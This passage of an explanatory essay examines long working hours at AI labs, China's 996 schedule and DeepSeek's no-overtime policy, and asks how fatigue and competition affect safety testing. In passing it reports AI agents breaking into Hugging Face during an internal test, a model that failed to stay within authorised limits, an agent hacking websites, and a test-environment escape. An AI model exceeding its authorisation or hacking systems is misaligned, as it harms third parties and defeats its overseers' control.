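Longer hours can make up for only a little of the lost time. A tester working 40 hours a week puts in 1,040 hours over six months (26 weeks). In a single 90-hour week, a tester puts in 90, so OpenAI would need between eleven and twelve times as many testers to do the same amount of work. Even then, the testers would have no time to return to a puzzling result after a few days or wait for an outside expert's reply.

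The Financial Times report appeared during the Codex sprint, which ended with the launch on 16 May 2025. Long hours and short tests therefore occurred at OpenAI in the same spring, but apparently among different people. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the lack of testing time. OpenAI also launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference, which fits that explanation.

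By late 2026 OpenAI was testing more dangerous models and giving some outsiders access before release. In September it classed GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, as the first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety rules, and restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version before release, according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. These steps could make tests more thorough without making them longer. The complaint in 2024 and 2025 was about how many days testers had, which these steps don't reveal.

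### What overworked staff have done about risk

People at these companies still voice concerns about AI in public despite their long hours. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories argue that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (full text in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

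Josh Batson told the Journal that researchers were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". Nine months later he signed in support of an effort to make slowing down possible. His name and that of OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, are on the list of signatories that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier*. So at least one person can be short of time and still think that the field is moving too fast to go without a way to slow down.

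The copied list has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) later gave a total of 1,324. French-Owen put OpenAI's staff at over 3,000 in mid-2025, so its 330 signatories would be at most 11 percent of its staff at that time. The list doesn't include working hours, so we can't tell from it whether the signatories include the most exhausted people at each company or are mostly people with more free time.

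Signing the letter also took only a minute and probably little courage. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories on the copied list withheld their names, perhaps because they feared for their careers or disliked publicity.

Other letters have asked more of the signatories' own employers. In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. In 2024, a smaller group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff asked for protection from retaliation and said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising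 concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Employees who never speak publicly about risk may therefore have thought about it carefully but be bound by such agreements.

Some employees who have doubts leave. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, who appears on the copied list as an Anthropic employee, resigned in September, before his shares had vested, with a warning that AI could kill everyone. If many people like him leave, those who stay will on average be less worried. But a single resignation can't show that this is happening, and his warning was about AI, not his working hours.

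The companies' own pauses are stronger evidence of deliberation than the letters, because companies that pause lose time to competitors. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. In response, OpenAI deactivated an unreleased prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, according to Nolan. It then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after incidents of its own. It had also halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities, a precaution that temporarily reduced one kind of testing.

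These pauses came after something had gone wrong, so they show that busy companies can stop and think after a failure, but not that they would have done so beforehand. OpenAI, however, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release. It had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported, citing the Journal. The decision to act on those results counts against any claim that people at a company with 80-hour weeks can't deliberate, though rested staff might have done it sooner or better.

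Some of the long hours also go into safety work. Batson studies what happens inside language models when they produce an answer, which could help people detect dangerous behaviour. If Anthropic halved everyone's week, it would lose some of this research as well as work that makes its models more powerful. The former OpenAI employee who spoke to the BBC went in at weekends partly to "make sure things aren't broken". Whether longer hours make a lab safer depends partly on how it divides them between building models and checking them, and outsiders can't see that division.

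### Long hours, short tests and the race

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the people building AI increasingly agreed that they might soon have to slow down, but thought no lab could do so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. That gives managers a reason to ask for both longer weeks and shorter tests, so long weeks and short tests could occur together at OpenAI even if fatigue did no harm.

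OpenAI's two-week pause doesn't fit the strictest version of this argument, since the company slowed down before there was any general agreement to do so. But the pause was short, and it followed an attack on another company, which gave OpenAI an unusually strong reason to stop. This suggests that competition does more to limit how long a lab will pause than to prevent it from pausing.

System failures can also cause long hours. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, told the BBC that internal systems had begun to fail more often after the company moved computing resources to AI projects, and that engineers often worked through the night to fix them. If a survey found more failures on teams with longer weeks, the failures might therefore have caused the long hours. The survey would need to record which came first.

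Air accident investigators routinely ask how much sleep the crew had. Someone investigating an AI system's escape from a test environment could ask the same about the people who set up the test and those who were supposed to monitor it. They would also need to know the hours people worked on similar tests in which nothing went wrong, because if everyone at a lab works 80 hours a week, tired people will have set up those tests too.

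Comparing the three labs won't do much to separate the effect of long hours from that of competition, because they compete for the same customers and staff and all seem to work long hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with shorter hours, offers more contrast, and a coordinated slowdown might offer even more. In a September 2026 letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together on pacing development and warned of a catastrophe resulting from "their rush to build" (New York State Assembly, 2026). If the labs agreed and lengthened their tests while their staff still worked 80 hours a week, competition would probably have been the main reason the tests were short. If testers had more time but still missed things that rested colleagues caught, the hours would be a problem in themselves.

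## The 996 schedule at Chinese internet companies and the court ruling of 2021

The 996 schedule that American startups borrowed emerged in China in the mid-2000s and was a staple of the internet industry there by the mid-2010s, according to JS Tan, a doctoral researcher at MIT and former software engineer, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Companies were competing for new users, and managers thought that releasing features quickly and constantly would attract them. A milder schedule, which alternates six-day and five-day weeks, is about as old. The China Project's *The people who work for TikTok are workaholics and they want more!* (2021) traces complaints about a similar schedule at Huawei back to 2006.

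Sources disagree about when a company first openly declared a 996 week. TechNode (2019) says that the classifieds site 58.com and the social media company Xiaohongshu did so in 2015, while The Economist's *GitHubbub* says 58.com popularised the schedule in 2016. Sixth Tone reported that staff at 58.com complained publicly, but that the company went ahead and others followed.

Long hours came with close supervision. Tan describes employees who wrote weekly or even daily reports, did one narrow job and competed with their colleagues in rankings. At the e-commerce company Pinduoduo, some reportedly worked up to 380 hours a month, or about 88 a week, while managers tracked their location and questioned long trips to the toilet. Tan believes this style of management discourages people from solving problems independently. If he is right, rankings could deter an engineer from reporting a flaw even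 if hours were shorter, much as harsh performance reviews could at OpenAI.

### The 996.ICU protest and Jack Ma's reply

In January 2019 the chief executive of Youzan, an internet company in Hangzhou, announced a 996 schedule for his staff, and the local labour bureau opened an investigation. On 26 March an anonymous programmer put a protest page on GitHub called 996.ICU, named for the risk that people who work 996 will end up in an intensive care unit. By 30 April, 240,000 users had starred the page, according to *The 996.ICU Movement in China*, an article in the Made in China Journal. Its supporters compiled a blacklist of more than 100 companies, including Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, and a whitelist of companies where people worked from nine to five, five days a week.

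The organisers wrote on the 996.ICU page that it was "not a political movement" and that they only wanted employers to obey the labour law. Browsers made by Tencent, Alibaba and Qihoo 360 blocked the page, but apparently not the rest of GitHub (Li 2019, *How Chinese tech workers are organizing the online #996 labor movement*). Supporters wrote a software licence that barred companies from using the code if they broke local labour laws, but only about 100 projects adopted it. Quartz reported that a few people took petitions to nine of the blacklisted companies. Otherwise the protest stayed almost entirely online.

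Programmers had put up with these hours for a decade or more before the page appeared. The Made in China Journal article attributes the anger to layoffs. Staff at big companies had accepted overtime in exchange for good pay, a career and some security. Then, in late 2018, the bike-sharing company Mobike laid off 30 percent of its employees, and in 2019 the ride-hailing company Didi announced cuts of 15 percent, or about 2,000 people. On this account, many protesters objected less to working 72 hours a week than to getting less in return, which would help explain why some employees later defended their overtime.

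Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, defended the schedule in April 2019. "I personally think that being able to work 996 is a huge blessing," he told staff (Reuters, 2019). He argued that most people never get such an opportunity and that nobody succeeds without extra effort. He also said Alibaba didn't need people who looked forward to an eight-hour day (Chen, 2019, *China’s Workers Are Protesting Tech’s Deadly ‘996’ Overtime Culture*). When critics attacked him, he wrote in a later post that he could have said something "correct" but that the world had enough people doing so (Fortune, 2019).

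Ma openly described using long hours to select employees, though he was selecting for ambition and said nothing about people with doubts about a product. Zhou Hongyi, who runs Qihoo 360, argued, as American founders now do, that employees who own shares won't mind 996. Richard Liu of JD.com denied forcing anyone to work 996 but complained that there were more lazy people these days. State media mostly sided with the programmers. People's Daily wrote that individuals found it "almost impossible" to refuse such hours.

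### What the law already said

The protesters could appeal to the law because 996 was already illegal for most employees. According to the Chongqing Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's guide *Working hours and overtime pay* (2023), the Labour Law allows eight hours a day and an average of 44 a week, with at least one day off. After consulting the union and the workers, an employer may normally add one hour a day. For special reasons it may add up to three hours a day, but never more than 36 in a month.

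A State Council rule of 1995 shortened the standard week to 40 hours. A 996 schedule adds 32 to that, and an average month has 52/12 weeks, so the monthly overtime is

(72 − 40) × 52/12 ≈ 139 hours,

or almost four times the limit. The organisers of 996.ICU allowed for breaks and counted 996 as at least 60 hours of work a week, which still means about 87 hours of overtime a month. The limit of 36 hours works out at a little over eight a week. A legal week is therefore about 48 hours long, close to the median in Ouyang's survey.

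The law also makes overtime expensive. Employers must pay at least 150 percent of normal wages for extra hours on a working day, 200 percent for a rest day without time off in return, and 300 percent for a public holiday. Someone who works all 72 hours of a 996 week does 20 extra hours on weekdays and 12 on Saturday, and should receive

40 + (20 × 1.5) + (12 × 2) = 94 hours' pay,

or 2.35 times the basic wage. With two hours of breaks a day, the multiple falls to about 1.9. The protesters' own figure of 2.275, quoted in South China Morning Post's *‘Developers’ lives matter’*, lies between the two. They added that people on 996 rarely got that much.

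### The model cases of August 2021

On 26 August 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security jointly published ten cases about overtime. They passed no new law, although headlines such as Global Times' *'996' working schedule banned for violating the law* (2021) reported a ban, and people still say that China banned 996 that year. The blog Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The 996 typical cases* (2021) explains that "typical cases" are edited summaries of disputes that other bodies have already decided. Lower courts must look for such cases when they handle a similar dispute and should find them quite persuasive, but they don't have to follow them. The document numbers suggest that the ministry took the initiative and the court agreed.

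The case about 996 involved a courier company, not an internet company. Zhang joined the company in the summer of 2020, and its rules required him to work 996. He refused, citing the legal limits, and the company dismissed him during his probation for failing to do his job. VOA (2021) reported that the high court ruled for Zhang, but according to the South China Morning Post, a labour arbitration commission decided the case, found the schedule unlawful and ordered the company to pay him 8,000 yuan, or about $1,230.

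Another of the ten cases concerned a man named Li, who died of overwork in December 2018. He had worked 319 hours that August, 293 in September and 322.5 in November, with fewer than three days off each month. This was roughly the 996 schedule that Ma called a blessing, which comes to about 312 hours a month before subtracting breaks.

Other cases dealt with how companies avoid paying overtime. According to the law firm summary on Mondaq, an employee's written waiver of overtime pay is invalid, and a company can't deny that overtime happened just because nobody followed its internal approval procedure. For ordinary staff, these rules may matter more than the declaration that 996 is illegal. McGregor (2021), in *The end of ‘996’?*, describes the practical gain as a clearer legal claim against unpaid overtime.

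### ByteDance gives up its working Sundays

The best-documented change of schedule, at ByteDance, came before the model cases. The company, which owns TikTok, had used the alternating six-day week since its founding in 2012, with staff working every other Sunday at double pay. In June 2021 it asked them whether to end the practice. Liang Rubo, the incoming chief executive, announced on 17 June that about a third wanted to keep the Sundays, a third wanted to end them and the rest didn't mind. He shelved the plan to end the Sunday shifts.

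A week later Kuaishou, ByteDance's main rival in short videos, said it would drop the same schedule, which it had adopted only that January. The China Project's *ByteDance finally reads the room and cancels six-day work weeks* (2021) reported that on 9 July ByteDance reversed its decision and ended its working Sundays from 1 August. ByteDance may have found it easier to stop once a competitor had, but public and official pressure was also growing on both companies, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. Fortune (2021) reported that two Pinduoduo employees had died within a fortnight the previous winter, the first after collapsing on her way home from work in the early hours, and that labour officials in Shanghai had opened an investigation.

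ByteDance employees saw their pay fall at the end of August. Yang and Goh (2021) reported for Reuters that some paychecks had fallen by 17 percent, while Caixin's *ByteDance Workers Take a 20% Pay Hit as Sunday Overtime Ends* (2021) put the loss at about 20 percent. Neither figure comes from company accounts, and Dao Insights' *ByteDance cuts pay after abandoning six-day working week* attributes the 17 percent average to a single employee.

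The two figures may describe the same loss. A standard year has about 260 paid working days, and 26 Sundays at double pay add the equivalent of 52 more. That is 20 percent of basic pay, but only 52/312, or 17 percent, of the total someone earned with the Sundays included. (Dao Insights puts the extra days at 20 a year rather than 26, which would make the loss about 13 percent.)

Some staff relied on this money. One employee told Caixin that research and development staff could earn 6,000 yuan for a single Sunday, and that he had applied for a mortgage without expecting to lose that income. At that rate, Zhang's compensation for losing his job was less than the pay for one and a half Sundays. Another ByteDance employee said weekend work was less demanding than weekday work and came with free meals and air conditioning, so he saw no reason to turn down the extra pay.

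Others were glad to see the Sundays go, or doubted that colleagues had freely chosen them. An engineer who had opposed the policy since he joined was disappointed when Liang first shelved the change. A former employee said that weekend work was officially voluntary but that "it'd be weird" if someone kept avoiding it. Some hadn't heard of the survey and wondered whether the company had polled only the people who stayed late. One Weibo user objected to holding a vote, writing that people also sell their organs willingly and no government polls them about it. Even so, the third of staff who favoured the Sundays is a large minority, and it shows that some employees did want long hours, as Ma had claimed.

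A product manager told Yang and Goh that his workload hadn't changed, which is the most useful remark for judging the effect on deliberation. If that was common, ByteDance reduced fatigue but increased time pressure. Staff could still work weekends if needed, and Global Times reported that ByteDance told them to apply through the company system. In November 2021 the company also shortened daily hours.

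The authorities faced a similar problem with food-delivery drivers, whom companies had pushed to meet tight deadlines despite the danger. When Meituan promised drivers compulsory breaks, a Weibo user asked whether those paid by the order would ride even faster to make up the time. Limits on hours need to come with limits on targets, or people may hurry more at work even if they are better rested.

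### Enforcement after 2021

TechNode wrote in 2019 that officials rarely enforced the Labour Law effectively, and Supreme People's Court Monitor did not expect ten summaries to end the culture of overwork. The summaries mainly helped people who brought a claim, and few employees will bring one while they still want the job. Eli Friedman, a labour scholar at Cornell University, told TechNode (2021) that China's universities were producing huge numbers of graduates who competed for jobs at the most prestigious companies, so the companies could "get away with it".

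Employers can also place staff outside the ordinary overtime rules. Mary Gallagher, a political scientist quoted in University of Michigan's *Chinese developers use GitHub to protest long work hours*, said that some tech companies could classify even lower-level staff as senior managers, whose overtime isn't counted. *北京市劳动人事争议仲裁典型案例* (2022), a set of model cases from the Beijing Municipal Government, confirmed that companies need not pay overtime to senior managers on irregular hours. But employers generally need official approval for irregular hours, and some don't get it. The law firm HSF Kramer describes a product operations manager in Beijing whose contract specified flexible hours that the authorities had never approved. To claim pay for evening and weekend work, the manager had to produce evidence such as old WeChat messages.

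Tan thought in early 2025 that most Chinese tech companies had responded to slower growth by pushing their staff harder, despite the backlash. That year the government campaigned against *neijuan*, or involution, the Chinese term for exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off. The campaign dealt mostly with price wars, but a March 2025 plan to raise consumer spending also told employers not to extend working hours illegally. Midea, which makes household appliances, started sending office staff home at 6:20 p.m. The drone maker DJI set a limit of 9 p.m., the time a 996 day ends.

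A campaign like this could, in principle, solve the problem founders complain about, since a company loses nothing by closing on Saturdays if its rivals must close too. But it would work only if officials checked that companies complied, and a company can send people home at 6:20 without reducing their workload. In 2026 Chinese law still had no separate ban on 996, so employees relied on the 36-hour limit that Zhang had cited and mostly had to enforce it themselves.

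### The limit at 35

Many Chinese employers prefer not to hire anyone over 35, and people in the technology industry often blame the long hours. Tan says tech companies favour the young mainly because they have no families and can work longer. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, podcast host Jordan Schneider repeated a harsher version. He said one generally hears that companies avoid people over 30 or 40 because they have children, can't manage a hundred hours a week, or might have a heart attack if pushed too hard. Tan gives no figures, and neither account is based on hiring records.

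Long hours can't fully explain the preference for younger workers. The Chinese civil service, which isn't competing to launch products, set an age limit of 35 for most applicants in the 1990s and raised it to 38 only in October 2025. DeepSeek also hires young, despite its shorter hours. A headhunter who worked with the company said it wanted three to five years' experience at most and that anyone with more than eight was "just a 'pass'". Someone who starts work at 22 reaches eight years at 30, so this filter is stricter than the usual age limit of 35.

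DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says he prefers young staff because he wants people without "baggage", who won't rely on experience to find answers. Schneider agrees that habits formed before the current kind of AI can do more harm than good. This argument fits AI research better than food delivery or online shopping, where companies preferred young staff before language models existed. Wages probably matter in all three. Schneider points out that a company can more easily pay top salaries to 25-year-olds than to 40-year-olds.

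If long hours were the main cause of the age limit, companies that shortened their week should have begun to hire older people, which could be checked at ByteDance after 2021. If wages were the main cause, the limit should tighten when companies cut costs, whatever their hours. Without hiring data I can only guess, but the examples of the civil service and DeepSeek both suggest that employers would still prefer younger workers if 996 ended.

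China's Labour Law gives courts little basis for ruling against age discrimination, because it forbids discrimination by ethnicity, race, sex or religious belief but doesn't mention age. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court gave special weight to a ruling against a resort company in Zhejiang that had rejected an applicant for coming from Henan province, which had nothing to do with the work. A lawyer could likewise argue that a 36-year-old programmer's age has nothing to do with the work, but an employer can usually find another reason for rejecting the applicant. So an engineer of 34 who refuses illegal overtime, as Zhang did, may win a case against the employer and then struggle to find another job.

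## Working hours at Chinese AI labs and DeepSeek's policy of no overtime

In late April and early May 2026, a group of writers and AI researchers from the United States and Britain spent nine days touring China's AI labs, and several of them published accounts of the trip. They visited companies from the 996 era, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and younger developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, estimated that they talked to researchers from about 85 percent of the leading labs.

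Several of the visitors had the impression that the researchers were very young and absorbed in their work, and had little to say about what AI might do to society. It is unclear whether long hours left them too busy to think about it, because the visitors disagreed about how long people worked. DeepSeek, which claims unusually short hours, has also released at least one model without publishing any evidence that it had tested for dangerous abilities.

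The visits were brief. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Nathan Lambert describes visiting six organisations in Beijing within 36 hours. In *Mandate of AI* (2026), Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, recalls long, ritualised question-and-answer sessions in conference rooms. Xu also had less formal conversations over Domino's pizza or in hotel lobbies.

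The hosts had something to gain too. One person who had met the visitors told the Beijing News that the trip was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. A company with that aim has reason to show its guests a calm office and cheerful staff. According to China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, the group generally met only a few people at each company, who did their best to make a good impression. Lambert's article in Interconnects praised the labs' respect for one another. A commenter who says they work at one of the labs replied that tribalism between them is real, and that Lambert may have missed it because nobody wanted to show it to a visitor.

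### Students, naps and holiday overtime

Lambert found that students made up a large share of the core contributors at every lab, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships. According to Xu, most of the interns are doctoral students in their mid-twenties who stay for one or two years and have the same access to data and computing power as permanent staff. In *Eight Days in China*, Matt White (2026) put the average age of the researchers he met at about 25. One lab told him it had high-school students on its team.

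The labs told Xu that the field is too new for experience to count for much. Universities have too little computing power for good students to try out their ideas, so professors are happy to let them intern at companies that have more. Such an intern is probably in a weak position to delay a release, because she needs the lab's chips for her research and its permission to publish, and she may be 24 and in her first job.

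Visitors' accounts of how long these researchers work conflict. Xu writes that some worked overtime during a national holiday and "likely slept on cots in the office hallway", and that one man with a fever felt obliged to entertain the group for two days. Another traveller's account also mentions cots in its subtitle, "Sleeping Cots, Robot Pharmacies, and the Race for AGI". White, who was on the same trip, writes that researchers often arrive at 10 or 11 a.m. and work until 7 p.m., and he calls it a myth that they outwork Americans through sheer hours. When he visited one lab on a holiday weekend, he saw perhaps six engineers at their desks.

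Both men could be describing the same office, since six engineers working on a holiday are doing overtime. White concedes that an empty office proves little, because researchers in both countries do much of their work at home. Xu only supposes that people slept on the cots overnight. They may have used them for naps after lunch, as people do in many Chinese offices.

Zhang Chi, who worked at ByteDance's AI division, Seed, from 2025 to 2026, describes this custom in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, a podcast interview. His colleagues arrived at 10:30 or 11 a.m. and left at 9 or 9:30 p.m. Nobody scheduled meetings between noon and 2 p.m., so people could nap or go for a walk, and dinner took another hour or hour and a half. Someone who kept the longest of these hours would be away from home for at least 11 hours but would work for only

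11 − 2 − 1 to 1.5 = 7.5 to 8 hours.

Over five days, that comes to 55 hours at the office and about 40 hours of work, so this schedule is probably more isolating than tiring.

Zhang's experience may not be typical even of Seed. His mathematics team was trying to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he found the atmosphere "pretty chilled out". He thought the pressure must be completely different for the teams that train ByteDance's main models and have to fix them when they fail. After his team reached silver-medal level in 2025, it had to take more responsibility for products, and he found the work less interesting.

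The pressure Zhang did feel came from test scores. Team leaders concentrated on the benchmarks they were responsible for, and a researcher whose model lagged too far behind could expect a poor evaluation. Zhang calls this "benchmaxxing" and says it produced models that did better on tests than in use. Like the rankings at older internet companies, it could discourage deliberation regardless of working hours, since time spent investigating a possible danger doesn't raise test scores.

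The visitors also arrived at an unusual time. Moonshot, Alibaba, Xiaomi, Ant Group and DeepSeek all released models between 20 and 24 April. If their staff work sprints before a launch, as people at OpenAI and Anthropic do, the group just missed them and might have found fuller offices at 10 p.m. a month earlier. White found Moonshot's engineers in a "post-launch stillness" and took it as a sign of their temperament, but they may have been recovering.

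### Why so few researchers talked about social risk

Lambert writes that when he asked about the economics or long-term social risks of AI, far fewer Chinese researchers than American ones had sophisticated opinions or any drive to influence the outcome. The Chinese researchers seemed to see such questions as a category error. Several people at different labs told Xu that "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" They said it with curiosity and no hint of worry.

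This silence was mostly about the long term. China Chatbot reports that some technicians had spent months trying to control AI agents, well before regulators issued guidance on them. One developer said the hardest part was preventing his company's agent from hacking websites. His team had written its own safety rules, partly based on the work of METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models. White likewise found safety researchers at most of the major labs, working on content moderation, legal compliance and misuse. This work counts as deliberation because it concerns how to release a product, even if nobody involved has a theory about humanity's future.

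How much difference the missing opinions make is also unclear. American researchers told Jasmine Sun, who was also on the China trip, that they were worried about AI, but they kept building it. An observer who saw only what American and Chinese researchers do at work might struggle to tell them apart.

Lambert first attributed the scientists' reluctance to "extreme humility" and wrote that they preferred not to comment on subjects they didn't know well. On 7 May, after publication, he instead attributed it to their upbringing and education in a system that doesn't encourage debate about how to organise society. He still thinks humility may play a part, but decided he had given it too much weight.

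Xu and Wang also blame the political system. Xu thinks ordinary researchers in China don't spend time and energy on concerns about AI's effects because they have no productive way to act on them. In a democracy, they could lobby a lawmaker or campaign in public. Wang thinks there is an implicit social contract under which the state decides what the future should look like and companies build it. She also noticed some caution, and writes that "your own redundancy" is the safest future to describe in front of Westerners who might write down whatever they hear.

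If Xu is right, researchers haven't thought much about risk because doing so would be pointless, but if Wang is right, some may have thought about it a good deal and kept quiet. An anonymous survey or interviews with Chinese researchers who have moved to labs abroad might show which is more common. Once it was safe to speak, researchers who had kept quiet out of caution would have a lot to say, while those who had never considered risk would need time to think about it.

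Some researchers gave Xu a simpler reason, which was that AI should of course be safe but their government should and could take care of it. That is sensible if the government is doing the work, but it may not be. China Chatbot, citing a late-night conversation, reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI models, was being fairly hands-off so that the industry could develop, and concludes that the practical burden of safety falls on the labs. One conversation is thin evidence about a regulator, but if this is right, researchers may be leaving the larger questions to officials who are leaving them to the labs.

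Readers of Lambert's article suggested narrow education as another cause. One commenter wrote that Chinese universities offer far less general education than American ones, and that people in technical fields leave ethical and social questions to specialists. The commenter added that many Chinese scholars write about AI's effects on society but rarely talk to engineers. The commenter who claims to work at a lab argued that building superintelligence takes people mature enough to be responsible for it, but that broader perspectives are in practice "often overwhelmed by a pure engineering mindset and also by power". Nobody has confirmed where this person works, but if the claim is true, at least one lab employee has thought hard about these questions and believes the obstacle is colleagues or managers rather than a lack of ideas.

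A Chinese lab may also worry less because it is behind. Technicians at Moonshot told the group that AI safety research was "overrated" and that they had too little computing power to need to study the dangers of superintelligence. One of them was more concerned about jobs. Their view is partly reasonable, since a lab that trails its rivals can watch what happens to their models first. But Wang cites a rough estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the United States leads by about seven months, which leaves little time to prepare.

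Xu explains the researchers' silence by their political system, and only then adds that they have "too much work in front of them", which the shortage of chips makes worse. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) supports him on the shortage, reporting that labs spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese-made chips. But the visitors' accounts can't show how much of the silence comes from workload rather than politics, schooling or the wish to please a guest, because all of these affected the same people at once. A better comparison would be with a lab in the same country that hires similar people and sends them home earlier.

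### DeepSeek's short working day

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says that staff "generally don't work overtime" and have no performance targets. He hopes that assigned work will take up no more than half of an employee's time, and says that in the other half "they can do whatever they want". The remarks come from a nearly four-hour discussion that Tencent Technology obtained and transcribed, according to *Despite China's 996 culture* (Royle, 2026) in Fortune.

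Liang would have had little to gain by exaggerating to employees, who know what time they go home, but investors might have believed him. Royle describes the event as a session with staff, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime* specifies that it was an internal discussion, not an investor meeting. Yet Liang refers to the employees as "them", which is an odd way to talk to people in the room, and DeepSeek was raising money that summer. The wording might be due to translation, but it leaves some doubt about the audience.

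An earlier and more detailed account, LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), says that most employees leave between 6 and 7 p.m. on weekdays. It is an unsigned English summary of a Chinese report from about March 2026. It also says that nobody clocks in, that there are no formal performance reviews or deadlines, and that the company pays for sports courses and gym visits after work. The summary doesn't explain how the departure times were established, and this information could have come from Liang too. Still, it predates the transcript by several months and largely agrees with it.

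LabIndex also calls DeepSeek the only core AI lab in the world that doesn't overwork, and says people at ByteDance, Google, OpenAI and xAI work 70 to 80 hours a week. This contrast is probably overstated. On Zhang's schedule, even a six-day week at ByteDance would mean at most 66 hours in the office, including naps and dinner. White's researchers, who stopped work at 7 p.m., kept roughly the hours that LabIndex attributes to DeepSeek. So the gap between DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals may be smaller than its reputation suggests, at least outside the weeks before a launch.

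Liang says DeepSeek has this policy because research needs a relaxed environment and the company does very few things. LabIndex adds that he thinks people can produce good work for at most six to eight hours a day and that tired decisions waste scarce computing power. If an engineer starts a training run on 1,000 chips late at night with a wrong setting, and nobody notices for ten hours, the mistake wastes 10,000 chip-hours that unpaid overtime can't recover. A Chinese lab can't easily buy more chips, so this kind of error hurts it more than it would hurt OpenAI.

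Liang's belief that fatigue harms judgement concerns research rather than safety, but a tired engineer might also misread a worrying test result. He has staked a great deal of money on this belief, which makes it more credible than a remark in an interview about wellbeing, but he could still be wrong. Labs with the same shortage of chips seem to have drawn the opposite conclusion, and some of them release updates more often. By LabIndex's count, Z.ai released five new versions of its models for agents and coding from early 2025 to about March 2026, MiniMax released four and Moonshot three, while DeepSeek released fewer.

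DeepSeek's short hours also depend on unusual finances. It took no money from outside investors until 2026. When Liang met some in 2023, he proposed a cap on their returns, and none invested. DeepSeek has offered consumers little beyond a basic chatbot and has mostly stayed out of image and video generation. It has therefore had both shorter hours and less commercial pressure than most of its rivals. If its staff deliberate more than people elsewhere, it would be hard to tell whether the hours or the lower pressure was responsible. If they don't, that would be evidence against both explanations.

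### Free time and safety testing

In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, which it claimed was only slightly behind the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the model's documentation didn't mention any safety tests before release. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results, but said it would be extremely irresponsible if it hadn't run any.

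The omission matters more for DeepSeek than it would for OpenAI, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. OpenAI can ban a user who tries to build a weapon, or withdraw a model, but DeepSeek can't recall V3.2. Hashim gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people found that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its publisher eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

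Hashim thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. A well-rested team could have considered the matter, reached the same view and decided that tests weren't worth the computing power. But Hashim argues that some future model will be dangerous, and that developers have to keep testing to know which one. DeepSeek has acknowledged that bad actors could exploit models with open weights, according to China Chatbot.

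DeepSeek's silence about tests on V3.2 is also poor evidence of what it did before releasing V4 in April 2026, or before any later release. V4 is much larger, with 1.6 trillion parameters in its biggest version, so anyone arguing that it is too weak to be dangerous would need new evidence.

If DeepSeek did skip the tests on V3.2, lack of time is an unconvincing excuse. LabIndex puts DeepSeek's research team at a little over 100 people. If each of them works 40 hours a week and half of that is unallocated, the team has about 2,000 free hours a week, equivalent to 50 full-time employees. One twentieth of that time would be enough for two or three people to look for dangerous abilities full-time.

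Free time at DeepSeek seems to go into research ideas instead, which is what Liang says it is for. LabIndex lists projects that other labs would probably not attempt, such as turning text into images before a model reads it, or consulting neuroscientists about how brains learn. The summary doesn't specify which of these began in unallocated hours, but they fit Liang's account of curious people following their interests. Most people who join a lab to build AI are presumably more curious about how to improve it than about how it might go wrong.

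DeepSeek also delays releases when it has a reason. Optimistic forecasts had V4 coming out in mid-February 2026, but it came out about ten weeks later, on 24 April. Wang had read that DeepSeek needed the time to move its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Similarly, an engineer at Z.ai told White that he has a whole month before each launch to make sure that two popular programs for running language models will work with the new model from the first day. By comparison, OpenAI reportedly gave its safety testers about a week for GPT-4o. Chinese labs that can set aside a month for compatibility work could presumably do the same for safety tests if their managers wanted them.

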